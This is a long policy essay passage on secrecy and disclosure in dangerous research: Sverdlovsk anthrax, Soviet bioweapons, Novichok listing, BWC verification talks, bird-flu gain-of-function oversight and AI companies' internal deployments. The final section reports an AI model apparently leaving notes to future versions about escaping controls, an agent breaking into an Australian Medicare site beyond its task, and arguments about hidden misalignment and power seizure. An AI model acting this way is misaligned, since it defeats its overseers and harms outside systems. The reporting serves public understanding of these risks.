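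Patients lost time because doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release. The study's case list shows that at least 27 of the people who died fell ill on 12 April or later. Antibiotics can usually prevent anthrax if people take them before symptoms appear, and only about 7,000 people lived in the most exposed part of the city outside the military compounds.

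If officers at Compound 19 realised quickly what had happened, they could have told the doctors whom to treat. Instead, medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households. Posters warned people about uninspected meat, and police stopped vehicles to burn it. Fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings, although this made little sense as a precaution against food poisoning. A vaccination campaign began in mid-April and reached about 80% of the 59,000 eligible people, so the response was of some use even though the authorities had warned the public about the wrong danger.

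Other governments lost the best early evidence that the Soviet Union was cheating. The American government raised the outbreak with Moscow in March 1980, during the BWC's first review conference, but it could not prove its suspicion or send anyone to investigate. The *disclosure lag* was 13 years to the first official Russian admission and 15 to the published study. Meanwhile, the programme grew. The Soviet government moved large-scale anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Alibek, who ran the plant for several years, said it could make hundreds of tonnes a year in wartime.

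Even a prompt investigation might not have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the BWC. Officials at Compound 19 later claimed that they had been working on a better vaccine in 1979, and the BWC allows vaccine research. The escape of less than a gram of spores does not show how many remained inside or why they were there. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994) reported only that the findings raised the possibility of a violation.

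### The defectors

Insiders gave Western governments information about the Soviet biological weapons programme that satellites and epidemiology could not provide. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described work on antibiotic-resistant plague and a programme reportedly ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought.

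The British and American governments kept this from the public and complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, apparently because they wanted his help in ending the Cold War and feared that a scandal would weaken him. In Carnegie and Carson's model, enforcers stay silent for other reasons, such as the fear of imitators, but the result was similar. The two governments negotiated while their own publics and the other members of the BWC knew nothing about it. Their discretion did get them some access, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts hid equipment and denied everything, following a plan that Alibek had helped to organise.

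Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed and added to Pasechnik's account. That year Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive biological work. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the epidemic, and in May 1992 newspapers quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon questioned the military explanation.

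### Why the trilateral inspections stalled

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another's experts visit biological sites. This arrangement, known as the *trilateral process*, could have supplied the inspections that the BWC lacked. It allowed visits to any non-military site at any time, with some protection for commercial secrets. The three governments left the rules for military sites until later.

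They never settled those rules. Western experts saw several more Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, but they most wanted to see the Russian army's laboratories, including Compound 19. Russia insisted on equal treatment, and its experts toured American sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. American companies disliked showing their methods to foreign visitors, and the Russian army did not want to open its laboratories on any terms. The visits had stopped by about 1996.

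Equal access suited Russia better than the other countries. Russian experts had little to find at a Pfizer factory, while the Americans had to weigh every demand for access in Russia against what their own companies would have to show in return. Inspectors with much stronger powers did uncover a hidden programme in Iraq, but Iraq had just lost a war. Yeltsin's government probably also had limited control over its generals. The American government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme. Russia denies it, and outsiders have never been able to inspect the military laboratories to find out who is right.

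### Nerve agents that were not on the list

The Soviet Union also developed new chemical weapons in secret. The treaty banning such weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), does provide for inspections. Governments signed it in January 1993, and it came into force in 1997. Its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. Routine inspections of industry need a more definite standard, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called *schedules*. The strictest is for chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. A country may keep no more than a tonne of these in total and must declare where it makes them.

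From the 1970s, Soviet chemists worked on a group of nerve agents now known as Novichok, or "newcomer". Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute behind the work, checked that it leaked no traces that foreign spies could detect. By his account, he found enough traces around the institute to worry about public health as well. In September 1992, just after diplomats had finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, revealed in a Moscow newspaper that the institute had developed a new agent. The Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov the next month and tried him for revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994.

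Mirzayanov had disclosed that the agents existed but not their chemical structures. The CWC's drafters could not list a chemical whose structure they did not know, and any diplomat who did know it had a reason not to mention it. Novichok agents were therefore illegal as weapons under the CWC's general ban but missing from its schedules, the lists that guide routine declarations and inspections.

In 2008 Mirzayanov published what he said were the agents' chemical structures in a book, *State Secrets*. Governments could then have proposed adding the agents to the schedules, but they were reluctant even to discuss them. In a 2009 diplomatic cable, which WikiLeaks later published, the United States told delegates to avoid conversations about the book. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to comment on the agents.

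This caution had some basis. Anybody could buy the book, but few readers could tell whether its formulas were right. A formal proposal from several governments would have answered that question and drawn the kind of attention that Bostrom warns about. But silence gave little protection to governments that already knew about the agents, and it left everyone else, including hospitals and many smaller countries, with less reason to prepare.

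In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Five months later someone used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility.

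The attack removed most of the reason for silence, because it showed the world that the agents worked. In November 2019 the CWC's members agreed to add them to the strictest schedule, the first time they had changed the lists. Some of the new entries cover whole families of related chemicals, so that slightly changing a molecule does not take it off the list. The change took effect in June 2020. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list.

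Listing the agents earlier would mainly have helped inspectors and customs officers know what to look for, and would have removed any excuse for making the agents openly. A government that was hiding a stockpile would not have declared it just because the chemical was listed in an annex.

### Two reasons why biology is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a general explanation of why some weapons treaties have good inspections and others have none. Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, so they classify it by two other properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, a government needs close inspection to be sure that a rival is not cheating. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors who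 come to check one thing will see many others, so governments will not want to let them in.

Each combination creates a different problem for people drafting a treaty:

| | Narrow uses | Used everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: governments rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: inspections must be intrusive, but governments can accept them | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones: a "dead zone" where agreements usually fail |

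Nuclear inspections are possible because a uranium plant is isolated from most of a country's other secrets. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for satellites and warheads, and it refused the inspections the Americans demanded. Missiles became easier to control, without any change in the treaties, once the military ones had moved into underground silos and each side could count the other's from space.

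Biological weapons work is easy to hide because germs are microscopic, the same equipment grows them for any purpose, and a vaccine plant can change its purpose quickly. Soviet anthrax research illustrates how closely medical and weapons work can overlap. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how a military institute developed a vaccine that cut anthrax cases tenfold. Its scientists later made the harmless vaccine strain resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients both treatments at once. The same skill would help someone design a weapon. The vaccine that health workers gave the people of Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from this line of research.

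Biotechnology is also used in medicine, farming and much of industry, so inspections threaten the trade secrets of many businesses that have nothing to do with weapons. This explains the trouble over Pfizer well, but the Russian army's refusal to allow visits less well. The army's biological laboratories were isolated from the rest of its forces, so a visit would have exposed few secrets beyond those the inspectors were looking for.

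Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, some divided into periods. They found that agreements failed for every technology in the dead zone, with the BWC as the only exception. They count the BWC as support because its verification is so poor. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since having either no treaty or a weak one would confirm it.

Chemical weapons are a harder case for Vaynman and Volpe. Chemical plants are also difficult to tell from weapons plants, and the chemical industry is at least as widespread as biotechnology, yet the CWC has inspectors. They class chemical technology as narrow because only specialised military units use chemical weapons, but they describe biological weapons in the same way, so something else must explain part of the difference. One possible reason is that a chemical arsenal needs thousands of tonnes of material,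 while a biological one can be grown from a small sample when needed. Another is that both superpowers had large, ageing stocks of chemical weapons they wanted to get rid of. The chemical industry also pressed for limits on inspections to protect its secrets, so the CWC's system was partly a negotiated answer to the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

### The talks in 2026

BWC members began negotiating a binding inspection system in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. They put verification back on the agenda only in 2022. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists Russia's 2022 accusations of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine among the events that prompted this. Without inspectors, it is hard to clear countries that have complied with a treaty, as well as to catch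 those that have violated it. The accused governments could deny the charge, but they could not ask a trusted body to check it.

A working group has met in Geneva since then to draft recommendations. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes broad support for the draft and recent objections from Iran and Russia. The group works by consensus, so any member can block the draft. In the August 2026 session, American delegates questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures on verification. They also objected on smaller matters, such as whether donors outside the treaty could contribute to a fund.

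This fitted poorly with President Trump's promise to the United Nations in September 2025 to lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised members to use the political opening instead of scrutinising the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical. Software might help to sort declarations, trade records or satellite pictures, but it would not give inspectors access to a closed military laboratory.

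Verification is also technically harder than it was in 1972. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that checks based on pathogen lists and facility visits are increasingly inadequate, because new biotechnology and AI have widened the range of possible threats. An engineered germ may not be on any list, and the same is true of a new nerve agent.

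CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text by the end of the August session. This agreement is provisional, because no paragraph is final until members accept the whole document. Almost all the text on what future verification talks might cover was settled, but it provides only for discussing verification. Controls on exports of biological materials and equipment, which some importing countries resent, remained in dispute, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

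The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding".

Some delegates have privately considered relying instead on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession. Investigators would look into alleged attacks, which are easier to observe than hidden laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone, but acknowledge that governments could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. This approach would have done nothing about Biopreparat, which spent nearly two decades preparing weapons without any confirmed use of them in war.

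## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous, 2011 to 2026

Biopreparat altered germs to build weapons. Civilian laboratories sometimes make similar changes to learn how a natural germ might start a pandemic. People often call this *gain-of-function* research, because the germ gains an ability, such as spreading more easily. The research is dual-use, and the altered germ could also escape by accident.

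People who argue about secrecy in this field often fail to distinguish whether scientists should publish their methods from whether the public should know that the work exists and who approved it. A government could keep the methods secret and still announce the project, because nobody could repeat an experiment from the names of the laboratory and its reviewers. Between 2012 and 2019 the American government did nearly the opposite. It agreed that two laboratories should publish their methods in full, and later approved more of their work without announcing it.

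### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It spreads poorly from person to person, and some experts doubted that it could ever spread better. That year two groups altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which WGBH (2013) calls the laboratory stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The NIH helped fund both. Neither group showed that its virus would spread among humans.

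Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011 and told a reporter that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. The public therefore knew roughly what the work had achieved before either paper appeared. But the government asked its security advisers for an opinion only after both groups had finished their work and submitted their papers to journals.

Those advisers were the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the board feared someone could use the details to endanger public health. Its members also worried about an accidental release, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University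 of Minnesota.

Senior NIH officials defended the experiments. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature, and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) replies that nobody ever did a risk-benefit analysis, and that such work has never predicted a pandemic. His first complaint is stronger, because research on one possible pandemic could be useful preparation even if a different one comes first.

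### Why the board changed its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. KFF, a health policy organisation, reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

Patexia's *Research on altered H5N1 virus uncensored* gives two reasons for the reversal. The board no longer thought that the papers would help someone make a weapon, and new evidence suggested that the results could help countries prepare for a pandemic. This account overstates how reassured the board was, because the board still mentioned "dual use concerns" in its statement, which MDedge quotes. Most members seem to have decided that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

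The revised papers also corrected the false impression that the virus had killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The editor of *Science* said the journal would make sure that Fouchier's paper was clear on this point, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Until then, most people had been judging the virus from alarming descriptions of unpublished data.

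A compromise was to give the full details only to researchers and health officials who needed them. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* names American and Dutch limits on exporting sensitive information as one obstacle. Without a way to do this, keeping the methods from terrorists also meant keeping them from flu experts in the countries where H5N1 was infecting people.

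Some members thought the second meeting was unfair. Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs the Minnesota centre, complained to the NIH that officials had designed the agenda to produce the result they got. The NIH had a stake in the outcome because it had funded the experiments and its leaders had publicly defended them. The Scientist reported that the NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice in April. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing, then granted it. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

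### The case for withholding methods

A journal can withhold a method and publish it later if it decides the method is harmless, but it cannot recall a published method that turns out to be dangerous. Most of the public also has no use for the details, since a voter can form a view on whether a laboratory should make a flu virus more contagious without knowing how to do it.

Withholding methods can also reduce accidents by limiting how many laboratories take up the work. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance of an escape every year. If two laboratories do the work for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is about 4%. If publication leads eighteen more to join them, the chance rises to about 33%.

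Withholding steps of the method would slow down even a skilled attacker, and an attacker may be less skilled than Fouchier or Kawaoka. The usual objection is that skilled virologists could work out the missing steps once they knew that the experiment had succeeded. This is plausible, since two groups had reached similar results independently. News of the success also carries some risk by itself, which is consistent with Bostrom's account of information hazards.

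A more serious objection to withholding details is that defenders need them too. Flu surveillance teams in many countries can use them to look for the same genetic changes in viruses from birds and mammals. Withholding is therefore easier to justify when few defenders would use the method, or when trusted readers can get it privately. The board wanted private access in 2011 but had no working system to provide it.

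The altered viruses were already in freezers in Rotterdam and Madison, and they were equally likely to escape whether or not *Science* printed the methods. The time to consider that risk was before the NIH funded the work.

### From a voluntary pause to a review panel

Leading flu researchers had voluntarily stopped this kind of work in January 2012, as biologists had stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. In January 2013, 40 scientists announced that they would resume the work, but only in countries with clear safety rules. The United States, the largest funder of flu research, did not yet have such rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

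Researchers were more open about their next plans. In August 2013 they announced that they wanted to alter H7N9, another bird flu strain, which had infected more than 130 people since March and killed 43. *Scientists plan controversial lab-made bird flu* (Neergaard, 2013) reports that the government promised extra scrutiny in advance. The public could therefore debate the experiments beforehand, without needing instructions for doing them.

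Laboratory accidents in 2014 made officials more cautious. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, may have inhaled anthrax that a colleague had failed to kill. The CDC also learned that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. This paused 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

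The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). It applied to projects likely to create an enhanced version of a pathogen that could spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. An agency such as the NIH would refer such projects to a panel in the health department. The panel asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. It then made a recommendation to the agency, which made the final decision.

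Officials now had to consider the danger before funding the work, which they had failed to do with the H5N1 studies. But the panel could review only the work that the funding agency judged dangerous enough to send it.

### Approvals without an announcement

In February 2019 the journal *Science* revealed that in 2018 the panel had approved new bird flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier. The health department had not announced the approval. Cushman (2019) reported in *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study* that the Wisconsin laboratory hoped to build the foundation of an early warning system for flu pandemics.

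Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, objected in the *Washington Post*. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses* (2019) summarises their argument that the research had moved ahead quietly, even though it could accidentally start a pandemic and the public therefore needed to know about it. They wanted people at risk to know what the government had approved and why, but were not asking for instructions on how to alter a virus.

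Officials replied that they could not publish the panel's reviews because these contained proprietary information and details of a competition for grants. They did not name the reviewers either. Protecting proprietary information justifies removing passages from a review, but it hardly justifies withholding the verdict. The NIH already publishes summaries of the grants it awards, and it normally names the members of the panels that score applications. Reviewers of controversial experiments might face more harassment than usual, but that risk is a stronger argument for withholding their names than for withholding the panel's reasons.

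A closed review still has some value because its members can read unpublished methods, question the scientists frankly, demand changes and refuse permission without spreading dangerous information. Fauci also saw a risk in openness, writing in 2012 that scientists had a responsibility to address the public's concerns but that the discussion might delay or even stop important experiments.

A closed panel cannot reassure people outside it. If it doesn't publish its decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether it rejects every dangerous project or approves them all. They also cannot check whether its members have conflicts of interest, and independent scientists cannot point out a risk the panel overlooked, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked a nuclear reaction. Foreign governments, whose citizens would also catch an escaped flu virus, learn nothing about how careful the Americans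 have been. The health department could have avoided most of these problems by publishing the panel's decisions and reasons with the methods removed.

### An experiment that surprised its funder

The P3CO panel could not review projects that nobody referred to it. In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper online about a hybrid of two strains of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. They had put the spike protein of Omicron, a mild but very contagious strain, onto the original strain. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, and newspapers reported that the university had created a deadly new virus.

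The university argued that its hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain, which had killed all of the mice. But the hybrid was much more deadly than Omicron, which had killed none. Whether the scientists had enhanced a pathogen depended on which parent strain they compared the hybrid with, and the rules did not specify one.

The NIH's infectious disease institute had funded the team but learned of the experiment only when the paper and the news reports appeared. One of its officials said that the grant applications had not described this work and that the university should have discussed it beforehand. The university replied that it had nothing to report because it had paid for the experiment itself and had used the federal grants only for tools and techniques.

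The university's biosafety committee, which included local residents, had approved the experiment, and so had the Boston Public Health Commission, a city agency. Boston regulates such laboratories directly, much as Cambridge began to do in 1977, so its oversight did not depend on who funded the work. The federal government had more expertise and wrote the national rules, but it could see less of this research than the city could.

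### The laboratory in Reedley

No authority knew about a laboratory in Reedley, California, until December 2022, when Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people at work, hundreds of mice and refrigerators full of vials. Officials searched the building in March 2023, and the public learned of it only that July.

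The company that ran the laboratory, Prestige Biotech, sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests and had no licence to operate there. Labels on the containers named at least 20 infectious agents. The CDC reported no sign of any pathogen on the government's list of the most dangerous ones, but a congressional committee later criticised it for relying on labels instead of testing the samples. Nobody has shown that the company altered any germs or intended to harm anyone, so the Reedley case is evidence about hidden laboratories, not gain-of-function research. A building-code officer found a room of infectious material that the national system for overseeing biological research had missed.

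A laboratory that takes no federal money can legally avoid most of that system. The funding pause and the P3CO review both worked by controlling grants, and the NIH's biosafety guidelines still do, according to the agency's summary of proposed changes (NIH 2026). A separate law covers private laboratories but requires them to register only if they hold a listed germ or toxin. A scientist with private money could alter an unlisted germ without having to tell any federal agency.

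### The new American rules

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy to replace P3CO and older rules on dual-use research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace the policy within 120 days and suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In the order, he criticised the NIH for approving money for life-science research in China and other countries where American oversight was limited.

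The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for work on a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or more contagious, and helping it resist treatment. Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

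Projects that might produce one of these outcomes can still be funded if a single national review body finds that the ban does not cover them. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. These requirements partly address the objections of 2019. But the report can leave out sensitive information, including confidential business information, so its value will depend on how much its writers omit.

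Under the policy, the argument over publishing methods also starts earlier. The policy treats information hazards as a possible harm, and a laboratory's safety plan can include warning a journal before submitting a paper, although journals remain free to decide what to print.

Scientists must declare in writing whether their projects are dangerous, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects declared not dangerous. If an audit always exposed a false declaration and nothing else did, a dishonest scientist would have at most a 25% chance of being caught. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to be at least four times the gain. Violators can lose federal money for up to five years, which is probably enough to deter a university laboratory that depends on grants but is much less of a threat to a company that has never received one.

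Institutions that receive federal funds for life science must now check all their research in the field and report dangerous or potentially dangerous work each year, whoever pays for it. This makes it harder for them to keep such work hidden by funding it privately. Boston University could no longer argue that using its own money made reporting unnecessary, though it could still argue about which strain to use for comparison. The reports are confidential, and agencies will treat them as business secrets where appropriate. The 2025 order had called for a public source of information about such research, including privately funded work where the law allowed.

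Laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. According to the policy, stopping dangerous work in all American laboratories would require a new law, and private research is left to a working group of officials. The policy therefore has no power over a company like the one in Reedley. A funding ban could also leave the government knowing less about this research if scientists move to private or foreign sponsors to continue it. The NIH had some influence over experiments in Rotterdam partly because it was paying for them.

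CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology says the ban covers broad categories of research and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some people who favour stricter rules also fear the vague wording will cause confusion. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the policy replaces lists of named germs with a judgment of each project's risk. A list is easier to apply, but it omits anything its drafters did not know about, as the lists of chemical weapons omitted Novichok.

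The details depend on guidance that each funding agency has to write. The policy sets a deadline of 120 days (17 November 2026) in one place and 180 days (January 2027) in another. Projects that the NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). As of mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, listed no such guidance.

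The NIH has made local oversight more visible. Since June 2025 it has published the members of the biosafety committees registered with it, and it expects institutions to post the committees' minutes. Outsiders can therefore learn who approved an experiment at a university without reading the experiment's methods. In August 2026 the NIH proposed extending its biosafety rules beyond genetic engineering to natural germs that cause human disease, but the rules would still bind only the institutions it supports.

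Companies that make synthetic DNA may be able to detect dangerous research outside federally funded laboratories. Under NIH guidance issued on 13 November 2026, scientists with federal grants must, from July 2027, buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The requirement applies only to those scientists, but a supplier that checks orders for dangerous sequences can check its private customers' orders too. Screening would not detect a laboratory that grew its pathogens from samples and ordered no DNA.

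## AI models used inside companies before the public knows of them

An AI company can run a powerful model for months without telling anyone, just as a private laboratory can work on dangerous germs without telling the government. *Internal deployment* means using an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public has access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on models that do privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's own systems. It includes models that are also for sale, because the freedom a model has inside the company matters regardless of who else can use it. Unreleased models raise a further problem because outsiders cannot test them.

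Before most products go on sale, they can hurt only the people who work on them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical car company that lets its employees drive overpowered trucks in a sealed arena. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that AI is more like a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. An AI *agent*, a model that can take actions such as running software or browsing websites, can reach other people's computers if it escapes its test environment. It may also lack the safeguards of the public version, because testers often remove them to see what the model can do.

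An employee could misuse a model the public does not know about, or a foreign government could steal it. The model could also damage its successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, so a flawed or hostile model would have many chances to distort experiments or spoil the data used to train the next one. Reuters reported that an OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping the company's controls. Sabotage of research is more speculative than break-ins, which happened several times in 2026, but it would be harder to notice because researchers do not know in advance what an experiment should show.

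### The argument against building AGI in secret

The most extreme case is a company training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote about this in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030.

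Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, while they used the system to automate their research and build a more capable one. They would fear that an announcement would cause a public backlash, make competitors race harder, or lead the government to shut them down. Secrecy would also be easier than in the past, because AI systems would do much of the work and fewer employees would need to know.

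Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares the people assessing safety to the physicists who asked whether an atomic test could ignite the atmosphere, but he expects them to calculate less and speculate more. His main worry is *misalignment*, in which an AI system has goals its developers did not intend. Developers can correct many such failures once they notice them, but some would lead the system to hide the fault. If the system is more capable than the people checking it, one such hidden failure could be catastrophic.

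Even if the system worked as intended, the people who controlled it would have unprecedented power. They could use the system to take over the government, or ask it how to avoid a trial for their earlier recklessness. Kokotajlo expects them to bring in the White House early. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one who already knew the secret would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would then have its own reason to keep outside experts away, since any of them might leak.

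Having too few people judge a system is a worry even if AGI does not arrive soon, because a small group can also misjudge a less capable system. The worry about power depends on a system being able to replace most of the people a would-be ruler normally needs.

Companies have so far been less secretive than Kokotajlo feared. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI, published a report on Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR identified, whose training ended between July and October. When the report appeared, the models had existed for at most about four months, near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, though nobody outside the company could use them yet. Employees also answered informal Slack polls about how much Anthropic's best internal model helped them, so probably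 more than a few dozen people knew about it. But Anthropic decided when to give METR access and could have refused.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make matters worse. He feared an intense race, which a company might win by neglecting safety or using its AI to seize power, and he thought the best protection was for well-meaning people to win it. He now believes that much of this race is happening anyway, that even well-meaning winners would be tempted to abuse their power, and that a serious slowdown would require international coordination.

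He does not want companies to publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy, because terrorists could use them. He proposes instead that:

- Chief executives should promise publicly not to build AGI in secret.
- Once a company's models reach a set score on certain tests, it should publish the best scores of its internal models.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers should have monitored access to every model the company is still using internally.
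- The company should publish a *safety case*, a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It should invite public comment and let employees criticise the document without asking permission.

The same small group would make the decisions, but Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking them. He says he is more confident about the danger than about any particular remedy.

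### Would disclosure help the wrong companies?

A published test score can show competitors that a line of research works and help them raise money to pursue it. Researchers with access to a model could use its answers to train an imitation. In some models of technology races, news that a rival is close behind leads both sides to take fewer precautions.

A rule that made every company publish its results might benefit careless developers the most. Companies that spend heavily on safety may also spend heavily on protecting their secrets, so they would lose more under the rule than careless companies would. Foreign developers could read the results without publishing anything in return.

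Kokotajlo replies that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what anyone announces, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying and hacking. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This is a good answer when the rival is a government with a large intelligence service, but a weaker one when the rival is a small American company. Even so, employees who change jobs and investors who want to know what they are paying for probably spread a lot of information through the industry.

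Events in 2026 cast doubt on the claim that companies already race as hard as they can. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation that involved tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A company that slows down for one reason could presumably speed up for another, such as news of a rival's progress. But the pause followed months of public criticism of OpenAI's agents, so disclosing unsafe conduct may have slowed the race, even if disclosing capabilities would speed it up.

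The risk of disclosure also depends on how much a company reveals. A rival that reads a safety case or a list of dangerous abilities still has to work out how to build the system, but an account of which research methods worked best would save it months. Kokotajlo's plan for 10,000 researchers is the riskiest of his proposals in this respect. Monitoring would catch some misuse, but researchers who study dangerous behaviour often want a version without safeguards, and legitimate work with that version is hard to tell from an attack.

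### How late outsiders heard in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the experimental model, which it did not intend to release, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent obtained internal files as well as public statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

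Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened after the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and took the site offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public a few days later.

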